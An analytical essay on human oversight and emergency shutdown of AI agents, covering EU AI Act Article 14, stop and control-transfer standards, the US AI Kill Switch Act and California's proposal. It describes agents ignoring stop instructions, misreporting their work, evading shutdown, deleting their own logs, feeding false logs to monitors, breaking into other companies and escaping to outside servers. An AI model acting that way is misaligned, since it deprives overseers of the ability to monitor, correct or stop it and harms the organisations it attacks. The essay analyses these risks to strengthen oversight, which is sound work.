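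Fink notes that the "human in the loop" may be an engineer who trains the system, an official who reviews its outputs, or someone who can stop it. These jobs need different abilities. She argues that people are not very good at checking whether an algorithm's outputs are accurate, but can give those affected a proper hearing. A recruiter is unlikely to notice that a score of 61 should have been 68, but can listen to an applicant explain a two-year gap in employment. An employer should therefore decide what it wants from oversight before choosing who will do it. Article 14 makes this easy to overlook, because one person could be given all five of the abilities it lists.

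She also warns that companies may use the overseer as an excuse to weaken other safeguards. Article 14 partly addresses this by presenting oversight as a protection especially against risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy. Providers may still rely on the overseer in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch its mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge it.

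That example comes from *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), in which the EDPS lists common assumptions about oversight that it considers wrong. One is that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. A system may continue even when it detects high uncertainty, unless its designers have given it a way to pass the decision to a person. The EDPS would like a welfare system, for instance, to alert an official when someone's income records conflict, and to transfer control if necessary. Article 14 requires that people can detect anomalies, but it does not require the system to issue a takeover request, as the UN's rules require of a car.

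The assumption that people who are allowed to override a system can do so in practice is also doubtful. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

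The EDPS does not offer its paper as a legal interpretation, and the Polish case can be read in favour of the Act. An adviser whose manager forbids overrides does not have the authority and support that Article 26 requires, so a deployer that ran a high-risk system this way would probably break the law. This would be hard to prove, because the written procedures would still say that advisers could override the system.

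Motives are harder to regulate. The EDPS describes an experiment on hiring and lending by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A recruiter who thinks the retailer prefers applicants without career gaps might therefore leave the faulty scores alone.

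The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research: a means of intervening, enough information, real freedom to override, and the right intentions. Articles 14 and 26 at least roughly address the first three. The law can't easily require good intentions, but employers can remove incentives that work against them, such as targets that reward recruiters for processing applications quickly.

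Enforcement will depend on how inspectors test human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. With a checklist, an inspector could confirm that the recruitment tool has a stop button and that the retailer has named an overseer. In an experiment, the inspector might plant 20 wrongly rejected applicants and count how many the recruiters reinstate. The Polish job centres might have passed the checklist but would have struggled with the experiment.

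Experiments on every system would cost too much, so it makes sense to save them for the most dangerous systems. The EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention similarly recommends more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high, and accepts lighter methods elsewhere.

### Stopping and reversing AI agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that kill switches and rollbacks may not work for AI agents. A kill switch, as they describe it, shuts a system down when certain events occur, so someone must anticipate those events. A rollback requires a clearly defined safe state to return to. Agents often work in new situations and take actions that nobody can undo, so both conditions may fail. In their view, Article 14 rests on the naive assumption that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and halt or reverse its actions.

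Their objection to kill switches mainly concerns automatic triggers. A person with a stop button can halt an agent without having predicted the problem, as long as they notice it in time. Nobody could have noticed the PocketOS deletion in time, because it took nine seconds. When mistakes unfold more slowly, a person can usually stop the agent if the control works from outside it. Their objection to rollbacks is stronger, since some deletions and messages can't be undone.

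These difficulties don't necessarily count against the Act. If nobody can oversee a particular agent effectively, Article 14 prevents its provider from lawfully selling it for high-risk uses. An employer could still use an agent that drafts a shortlist and waits for a recruiter before contacting anyone. Gardhouse and colleagues note that such oversight adds costs and undermines the main attraction of agents, their autonomy. In hiring, it seems acceptable to give up some autonomy to keep rejections reversible.

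They also argue that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures without clearly requiring deployers to carry them out. This seems too pessimistic, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which have to describe the oversight measures. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures, which assumes that they will implement them. Still, a small employer shouldn't have to piece this duty together from several provisions, and the Commission could settle the matter in its guidelines.

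Providers that build their products on another company's model face a harder problem. The provider of a recruitment agent, for example, must help overseers understand the agent's limits, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act's disclosure rules for model makers are not detailed enough to support this. The 2026 amendment should help. The amended Article 25 requires the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and authorities can fine companies that break this rule. But the supplier can share only what it knows, and it may never have tested how the model behaves when connected to an employer's email and personnel files.

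## Technical standards for stopping and transferring control

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to let people halt them in a "safe state", but doesn't define the term. EU lawmakers usually leave such details to technical standards. Committees of experts from companies, governments and other organisations write these standards, which are generally voluntary. Several cover stopping a machine or intervening in an AI system, but no single standard settles who may switch control, at what stage, what takes over and how control returns.

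### Emergency stops on machines

The International Organization for Standardization's *Emergency stop function* (2015), usually called ISO 13850, applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those that an emergency stop would not make safer. A single human action must trigger the stop, which overrides the machine's other functions without impairing protective ones, such as releasing a trapped person. The stop lasts until somebody deliberately resets it. The reset must not start the machine, so somebody must decide separately to restart it.

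Designers must also ensure that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing the stop button. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a press can then stop the machine at once, because the designer has already made sure that stopping creates no additional hazard. A system that assigns hospital beds could meet this requirement only if the button also summoned a nurse with an up-to-date bed list. Otherwise the person at the button would have to weigh bad assignments against none at all, and might hesitate.

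An emergency stop adds to a machine's other safeguards and must not replace them. Under the same principle, an AI provider could not offer a stop button as a substitute for limiting what its system can do.

### Three ways to stop

The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 60204-1, *Electrical equipment of machines* (2016), sorts stops into three categories. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. The table applies the machine descriptions from Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* to the agent that was moving 10,000 customer records.

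| Category | What happens to a machine | What might happen to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Its program ends and it loses its access at once, perhaps with one record in both databases |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | It finishes the current record, then its program ends and it loses its access |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | It finishes the current record, then waits with its access intact |

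The comparison is inexact because a robot arm can't keep working without power, but a command that an agent has already sent may still run after the agent's program ends.

The right stop category depends on the machine's risks and on what it has to do, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*. Universal Robots uses category 0 when a robot exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault. Category 0 suits these cases because a controlled stop relies on the robot's control system, which may have failed. The company uses category 1 for the emergency stop button and category 2 for a protective stop, in which the robot holds its position.

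The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If an employee suspects that the agent itself is at fault, a category 0 stop is safer, because an agent that sends five emails a second could send another 50 during a ten-second controlled stop. A category 2 stop suits a routine check because the agent can resume quickly, but the agent keeps its access to the databases while it waits, which remains a risk. ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

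None of the three categories includes transferring the agent's remaining work to anyone else. This seldom matters for a press, because a sheet of metal can be pressed later.

### A vocabulary for transferring control of AI

*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) is the international document that deals most directly with control transfer. The ISO/IEC joint committee on AI wrote the 34-page document as a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. It is mainly guidance but also contains requirements.

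Its definition of control comes from engineering. Control means comparing a system's output with the expected output and "taking corrective action" when the two differ. A controller is an "authorized human or another external agent" that does this. Controllability is the property "which allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". For this to be possible, the system must show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to act, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

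An agent fails the first condition if it reports that it has moved every record when it has skipped 200, because the employee doesn't know that anything needs correcting. The agent that kept deleting emails after its user told it to stop failed the second, at least through the channel she was using. TS 8200 defines an "out of control state" as an unsafe one in which the system can't receive or carry out feasible instructions. It lists a lost connection and a shortage of resources among the possible causes.

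Controllers act through control points, such as a switch or a software function. Suppose the bed scheduler has three control points, which pause new assignments, change a single assignment, and set which wards the system manages. If the night manager may use the first two to deal with urgent problems, those two are the night manager's span of control. In the morning, the night manager releases them and the day manager takes them over. TS 8200 calls the release "disengagement" and the takeover "engagement", and together they make up a transfer of control.

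In this example, the scheduler assigns beds throughout. Under TS 8200, an external agent controls an AI system, which never controls itself, so a transfer changes the controller and need not take any work away from the AI. The original proposal for the document, on the website of the British standards body BSI, described a transfer "between an AI system and a human or another external agent", which is closer to what happens when a nurse takes over assigning beds.

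Other standards use the same words differently. In ISO 13850, the span of control is the section of machinery that a stop button affects, whereas in TS 8200 it is the set of controls that somebody may use. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Handover* quotes a railway standard in which handover passes both authority and responsibilities from one organisation to another. TS 8200's definition of transfer doesn't mention responsibility. A railway that bought an AI scheduler could therefore complete a "transfer of control" under TS 8200 while the railway standard still required it to settle who was responsible.

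### The steps of a transfer

The definitions in TS 8200 and its account of how systems change state suggest the following sequence for a person who takes the beds from the scheduler:

1. A condition set in advance is met, or someone decides to intervene.
2. The nurse takes over the relevant control points and may confirm having them. If someone else held them, that person releases them.
3. The nurse gives an instruction, such as to stop assigning beds. This is a separate step, because a transfer gives the nurse the controls without using them.
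4. The scheduler starts the change and, if necessary, adjusts to how its surroundings react.
5. The scheduler either reaches the intended state or fails to reach it.

The definitions don't specify whether release or takeover comes first in the second step. If the night manager releases the controls first, nobody has them for a moment, and if the nurse takes them first, two people may give conflicting instructions. TS 8200 also defines an atomic operation, which the system is guaranteed to perform either completely or not at all. Designers could avoid both problems by making the exchange atomic, so that the night manager keeps the controls until the moment the nurse has them.

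For the fifth step, TS 8200 suggests that if the change fails, the system can return to its original state and then either try again or stay there. That is reasonable when a system that is working properly fails to start a new task. But if the nurse stepped in because the scheduler was holding beds empty, returning to the original state means it will keep doing so. A hospital needs another option for this case, such as disconnecting the scheduler from the ward screens.

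The specification also warns that a change of state can have irreversible side effects, for example in manufacturing. It recommends that stakeholders consider the time, energy and other resources a transfer takes, and says a transfer should ideally stay within "reasonable" limits. It sets no time limit in seconds, presumably because no single limit would suit both a car and a hospital.

### Safe states and unknown ones

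Unlike the AI Act, TS 8200 defines a safe state. It is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A system can work exactly as specified and still be unsafe, or fail and still be safe. In the document's example, an AI system blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will struggle to repay. This failure doesn't by itself make the system's state unsafe. The applicant might dispute that, as might a European regulator, because the AI Act treats assessing people's credit as high-risk.

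Uncertain states count as unsafe, so the controller can step in under conditions nobody planned for without the designer first having to show that those conditions are dangerous. TS 8200 acknowledges that systems built with deep learning can always have unidentified states, because nobody can determine all their possible outputs in advance. Designers can still define the few states that the system should be able to reach when somebody intervenes, and test whether it reaches them.

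Under a strict reading of the rule, a hospital monitor that can't classify 2 per cent of 500 daily bed assignments would call a nurse ten times a day. The hospital would have to accept those interruptions, improve the monitor or let the scheduler carry on in some uncertain states.

The specification covers testing in more detail than who has authority to control the system. It has separate parts on verification and validation, including validation after the system has been in use, and gives examples of how to record the results. But it "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". The controller must be authorised, but the organisation has to decide who gets that authorisation.

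### The European draft on human oversight

A standard can make compliance with the AI Act easier to prove. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A standard cited this way is called a harmonised standard.

Suppose the Official Journal cites a standard on human oversight and the provider of a recruitment tool follows it. An inspector would presume that the tool meets the parts of Article 14 that the standard covers, unless evidence showed otherwise. Another provider could comply in a different way, but it would have to prove that its tool meets all the requirements of Article 14. Neither provider would gain a presumption about accuracy or data quality, which other standards cover.

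Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards through their Joint Technical Committee 21. The one on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks a draft. Human oversight was originally planned for Part 1, with logging and transparency, according to *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025) from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. In March 2026, the institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) listed it in Part 3 with transparency. The current draft covers only human oversight.

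The German standards body DIN released *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, on August 7 and accepted public comments until October 7. It still lists the document as a draft. The committee normally works through the comments before the national bodies vote. After the final standard is published, it would create a presumption of conformity only once the European Commission had it cited.

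The published table of contents suggests that the draft will make Article 14 more specific. It lists "reaction timeframe" under risk management, which suggests that the time allowed will depend on the danger. Another heading covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, such as when an agent deletes a database in nine seconds. Other headings cover overload, which Waymo's remote workers experienced during the power cut, and testing for automation bias. Article 14 itself requires only that overseers can remain aware of that bias.

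The draft divides oversight into reviewing decisions afterwards, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. It treats disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as separate functions, and has another heading for moving the system to a safe state. A further heading covers limits on the risk that remains when the deployer carries out the oversight measures. Strict limits could stop a provider from leaving serious problems for an employer to catch.

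No heading in the draft mentions a takeover request, a fallback or the return of control to the AI. This is understandable, because Article 14 doesn't explicitly require them and the draft is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The deployer usually has to find a nurse or recruiter to take over.

Because a harmonised standard has legal effects, it matters who writes it. According to the European Ombudsman, who received a complaint about the process, the Commission met the complainant's representatives in January 2025, at the complainant's request, to discuss transparency rules and the range of experts on the committee. Officials can't easily write such detailed technical rules by themselves, but companies that can spare experts have an interest in rules that cost little to follow.

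### International guidance and NIST's framework

ISO and IEC are drafting ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). TS 8200 covers the technical property of controllability, and the new document extends it to the people who control and monitor an AI system. The project began in August 2023, and a 12-week ballot on the draft opened in November 2025. DIN's project page still lists it as a draft. As guidance, it would advise organisations on oversight without setting requirements.

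The European committee declined to develop its AI standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). This has some justification, since a standard for the AI Act must protect fundamental rights as the EU understands them. But a company selling the same system in Berlin and Tokyo may have to follow two documents on human oversight.

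The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It calls for organisations to have mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and to assign responsibility for using them. Superseding a system can mean replacing it, but the framework doesn't specify a replacement. It also calls for evidence that a system can fail safely, particularly outside the conditions it was built for.

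A trigger based on departure from intended use is broader than a list of known faults, so it could cover an AI shopkeeper that offers to deliver products in person while wearing a blazer. It may miss a system whose intended use is itself harmful. In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents and how well developers can undo an agent's unwanted actions. The following month it announced an initiative on standards for agents.

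### What the documents leave open

The table compares what the documents publicly specify. A dash means that a document publicly specifies nothing on that point. The table omits ISO/IEC 42105 because its published scope is too general to compare.

| Document | Trigger | Authorised person | Time limit | What takes over | Handback | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 with IEC 60204-1 | An emergency | No restriction | — | — | Manual reset, then a separate start | Functional tests of electrical equipment |
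| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | A set condition or a controller's intervention | An authorised person or other external agent | "Reasonable", with no figure | Another controller | Release of control, with no stated condition | Verification and validation |
| prEN 18229-3 (draft) | Includes alerts | A "designated person" | A reaction timeframe | — | — | Tests for automation bias |
| NIST's framework | Results inconsistent with intended use | Whoever the organisation assigns | — | — | — | Evidence that the system can fail safely |

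The documents are weakest on what takes over from the AI and when the AI may resume control. Even where TS 8200 provides for another controller, that controller may only supervise the AI and be unable to do the AI's work. The machinery standards have the clearest rule on restarting, but someone can press reset before anyone has found the fault.

Rules written for a single use can be more complete than general ones. UN Regulation No. 157 requires an automated driving system to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over, and to stop the car if nobody responds. ASTM's F3269 provides for a backup that takes over from an untrusted aircraft function.

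### One standard or many

The best argument for a standard that covers every sector is that companies increasingly use the same AI agent for different jobs, such as screening job applicants and ordering hospital supplies. The agent's provider can't build a separate stop mechanism for every industry, and a buyer shouldn't have to learn a new meaning of "transfer of control" for each product. A common standard would also help sectors that have no specialised regulator. Inspectors could reuse some tests across sectors, such as stopping an agent at random moments and counting its unfinished actions.

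But a common standard can't specify much about what should happen after the stop. A driver may need ten seconds to take over, while a nurse who needs ten minutes may still be fast enough. A car can stop on the hard shoulder, but a power grid has to keep running. A single time limit for all three would probably have to be as vague as "reasonable". Specialists can also develop better tests for their own field. ISO's *Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), for instance, gives researchers guidance on experiments in which either the car or the driver starts a transition to a lower level of automation.

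Machinery standards combine the two approaches. ISO 13850 belongs to a middle layer of standards, each covering a safety aspect or safeguard common to many machines. The layer above sets out basic principles, and the layer below gives detailed requirements for particular machines. Where a machine-specific standard differs from a more general one, the specific standard takes precedence. A general AI standard could similarly require every deployer to fill in each column of the table and test the result. Standards for hospitals or banks would then set the time limits and the minimum acceptable fallback.

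Combining a general standard with detailed sector standards seems better than relying on either kind alone. But because the sector standard would take precedence, an industry could use it to weaken the general rule, so the general standard would need some minimum requirements that no sector could remove. The detailed standards would also take years to write, and some uses, such as general office work, might never get one. For those uses, the general standard would need a default, which could require the deployer to name a person or system that can do the work or to show that the work can safely wait.

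## Shutdown on government order: the US AI Kill Switch Act and California's proposal

Technical standards leave the decision to stop an AI system to the organisation that runs it. Several US lawmakers want the government to be able to make that decision too. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

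Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. Otherwise, someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would then be in a better position to promote it, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on November 18.

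Other proposals are also at an early stage. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), links to a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Thomas Kean. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect Kennedy's bill or two other AI bills to advance. The UK government has refused to take this approach.

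### Which companies the bill covers

H.R. 9917 covers an AI system if the computing power needed to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies only to companies that run such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that.

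The revenue test could exclude new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill could not have covered Fable 5 before January 2027. If it applies to a company's whole family of models, the bill would usually cover a leading company's new model from its first day. Testing each model separately would exempt models during the months when people know least about how they behave, so the department would do well to rule out that reading.

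A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department considers risky
- shut the system down

The third ability is the most useful in an ordinary case of misuse, because it can stop one criminal without affecting anyone else.

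### What counts as an incident

The Secretary can order a company to act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds.

| Kind of incident | An example |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | An agent disables the program that is supposed to end it |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage | A system that balances a power grid causes a long blackout |
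| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | An agent deletes entries from its own activity log |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | An agent gains unauthorised access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model |

The threshold for deaths and damage is easy to apply, but it is met only after a disaster. The other three kinds of incident can occur before anyone is hurt, which makes them more useful for prevention but much harder to define precisely. Loss of control, for example, requires no minimum level of harm. An assistant that keeps deleting a user's emails after she tells it to stop might meet the definition, since nobody intended it to pursue that goal.

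The company would have to report each such incident to the department within 15 days of learning of it. If its agents carried out 100 million tasks a day and one in a million went wrong in this way, it would have to file 100 reports a day, and a serious case could easily get lost among them.

None of the four kinds counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The bill's supporters could reply that it defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", which agents have left once they break into another company. That reading is reasonable, but it doesn't address the fact that the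 model was unreleased.

The press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the break-in and to the government's action against Anthropic's models in June. The June case doesn't fit the bill's text well either. The government acted because it had concluded that the models' guardrails were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Weak guardrails make an incident more likely, but the bill lets the Secretary act only after one has occurred.

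As drafted, the bill might therefore not have applied to either of the events its sponsors cite. This may be partly because of timing, as one available draft is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Congress could fix this by covering unreleased models and tests that escape their environment, and by letting the Secretary order limited measures when there is a credible risk of an incident.

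### From the order to the appeal

The Secretary would act through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. Any action the Secretary ordered would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

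The company must then preserve the model's weights and the records of its activity, notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must check this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. It must also report to Congress on why it acted and what it ordered.

Suppose the Secretary orders a shutdown at noon on a Monday. The company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the system must stay off in the meantime. If the company uses the full 48 hours, the department has until noon the following Monday to decide. If the department doesn't answer by then, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

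The order has no end date, and the bill does not specify when the system may be restarted. This is a serious gap, because most repairs would probably take more than 48 hours. A company that fixed the fault in three weeks could no longer use the reconsideration procedure. It could go to court, but the court would review whether the original order was lawful, and it may well have been. A better rule would let the company apply for a restart at any time and would specify what the company must prove.

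A company that breaks the bill's general requirements could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it violates the section on emergency orders. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, or about $137 million a day, the maximum penalty would be about 15 per cent of revenue, which some companies might accept for a short time. The department can also refer a case to the Attorney General, who can ask a court to step in.

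The bill also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. This is sensible for a late form or a faulty log, but a company might also discover during an emergency that its kill switch does not work, repair it three weeks later and argue that it had committed no violation. Regular tests would make the company more likely to find the defect before anyone needed the switch.

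### The backup that the bill does not require

The bill puts throttling on a list of measures that the department must consider requiring when it writes its rule. The list also includes restricting a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. Throttling is not one of the four required abilities, although Lieu's office says companies would have to be able to throttle their systems, and TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* describes the bill in the same way.

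Moving those operations is the only fallback in the bill. The department must consider it but may decide not to require it. The section on emergency orders refers back to the four required abilities, and moving operations is not one of them.

That section leaves some room for a fallback, because an order "may include" the four actions and so could arguably include others. For example, the Secretary might order a company to move its customers to an earlier model. But if the rule did not require the company to prepare a backup in advance, it might need days or weeks to set one up.

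Suppose a hospital's bed scheduler depends on a model that the department orders shut down. The company has to notify the hospital only after it receives the order, so the warning may arrive when the scheduler has already stopped. The hospital then has roughly three choices:

- **An earlier version from the same company.** This is probably the quickest choice if the company has kept one running, but the order might cover that version too.
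- **A model from another company.** This avoids faults in the first company's models, but the hospital must have connected and tested the second model beforehand. Many other customers may also want to switch at once. If the first company handled 40 per cent of all requests and the others handled 60 per cent, the others' workload would rise by two-thirds.
- **The hospital's own staff.** This works whichever model has failed, provided the staff have kept up their skills.

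Congress could add the backup to the list of required abilities. That would help the hospital with the first choice, but an AI company cannot supply a nurse who knows how to assign beds. Because H.R. 9917 places its duties on large AI companies, a separate rule would have to cover hospitals and other essential services. The EU AI Act does place duties on deployers, but it does not generally require them to have a fallback.

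### California's proposal

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued executive order N-9-26. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, including a kill switch, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). In the order, Newsom asked a group of experts how AI companies and the state could ensure that someone could shut down a dangerous model before it caused more harm.

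California published its proposal on November 18 in a report that its Government Operations Agency developed after consulting four experts and the state's emergency services office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified procedures for containing risks and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

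According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, and developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down.

| | H.R. 9917 | California's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order a shutdown | The Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials |
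| When they may order it | After a covered incident | In an emergency, when a company refuses to act |
| Proof that the shutdown works | A check after each order | A demonstration by the developer |
| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 15 days | 48 hours for critical incidents |
| Status in early December 2026 | A bill in committee | Recommendations for legislation |

California's demonstration requirement is the better approach because it can reveal a faulty switch before an emergency. The shorter reporting deadline also makes sense. Under a 15-day deadline, an agent that breaks into one more company each day could reach 15 companies before anyone had to report the first break-in to the government.

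A rule that lets the state act only after a company refuses to contain its system is harder to judge. It leaves the first decision to the people who know the system best and makes the state's power a last resort. But a company can fail to act without refusing, as OpenAI did when its staff let the hacking test continue after the first alert. A law would need to treat a company as having refused if it has not contained the system by a deadline, such as two hours after the state's request.

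The state would also rely on outside auditors to check companies' safety measures. A METR employee told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that they keep getting work. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. This would be especially useful for shutdown tests, because a company could otherwise choose an auditor who tests only the easiest case.

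California's legislators can introduce bills from December 7. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them to give the state "real shutdown authority". Congress could still limit what laws they can pass. The introduced version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill on AI oversight, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. On November 19, one of its sponsors published an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws, but the text had not been published when Broadband Breakfast reported on it. Lieu also opposes federal standards that would prevent states from setting stricter ones.

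### Who controls each switch

A government order is useful only if it reaches someone who can carry it out. Feldgoise and colleagues explain that people can stop an AI system at many levels, from the chips and electricity it runs on to the software and networks through which it acts. Each level has at least one "intervention owner", who has technical control over the switch and may be neither the system's developer nor its owner.

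Suppose a criminal uses a paid account with an AI company to break into hospitals' computers. The criminal sends requests from a rented server through a popular coding program.

| What someone cuts off | Who could do it | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|
| The criminal's account | The AI company | Probably nobody |
| The server's internet address | The AI company or a network operator | Anyone who shares the address |
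| The coding program's access to the model | The AI company or the program's maker | Everyone who uses that program |
| One chip | The data centre's operator | Customers whose requests the chip is handling |
| The whole data centre | The data centre's operator | Every customer it serves |

Closing the criminal's account is the best first step. If the criminal opens new accounts faster than the AI company can close them, blocking the address may help until the criminal rents another server. Disconnecting one chip would achieve little, because the company would normally send the requests to another. Closing the data centre might stop the attack, but it could also take down services that the hospitals need while they recover.

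The choice changes if the attacker is an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge. Closing an account won't stop a copy running on someone else's server. The authorities would first have to find the server, then contact its operator, and perhaps ask several network companies to block the server's connections. Feldgoise and colleagues conclude that such a case may need a combination of broader measures and more coordination.

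They recommend that whoever issues an order should know where the incident comes from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. H.R. 9917 provides for that check through its audit. It is weaker on who controls the measure, because the Secretary can give orders only to a covered company. In the example, the department could direct the AI company to close the account, but the bill would not generally let it give orders to the network operator or the data centre.

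### Cutting the electricity

People often suggest cutting the power to an AI system as a last resort. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do this quickly and legally today. It places cutting the power last in a sequence of six measures.

| Measure | Who acts | Why it might fail |
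|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | The developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing |
| Voluntary network disconnection and removal of credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies run on computers outside the developer's control |
| Shutting down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
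| Forced network disconnection | Network companies | The authorities miss one of the connections |
| Cutting off grid power | The utility, grid operator or government | The facility has backup power, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The researchers imagine a fairly ordinary case because legal obstacles might matter little if civilisation were in danger. A mid-sized firm licenses a model from a leading developer, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in rented data-centre space. The developer has set terms for the firm's use of the model but controls neither the adapted agent nor the computers it runs on.

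Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials for itself, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It begins to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

H.R. 9917 would probably help little in this case. The firm is too small to meet the revenue test. The developer may be large enough, but its kill switch can't stop the firm's copy of the model. The Secretary could order the developer to shut down its own service, but that would affect millions of customers and leave the agent running.

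Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. The authorities might not be able to locate the computers. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so a dangerous system could run in many places that are smaller and harder to notice than the data centre that produced it. Backup power on the site might keep the system running. Some of the legal powers the authorities would need are untested, and many organisations would have to cooperate.

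The researchers cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. In the summer of 2025, data centres ran on backup power for several days after a fire at an electrical substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, according to Gottlieb, in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*. Hospitals and banks rely on data centres to keep running through a power cut, but the backup power that makes this possible also makes data centres hard to switch off from outside.

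An official who wanted to cut the power would therefore also have to stop the generators, which the data centre operator usually controls. If the operator cooperates, it can turn off the agent's computers and leave other customers' computers running. If it doesn't, the researchers think the most realistic route is a court order against the operator. Cutting the grid connection is at best a weak backup to that order.

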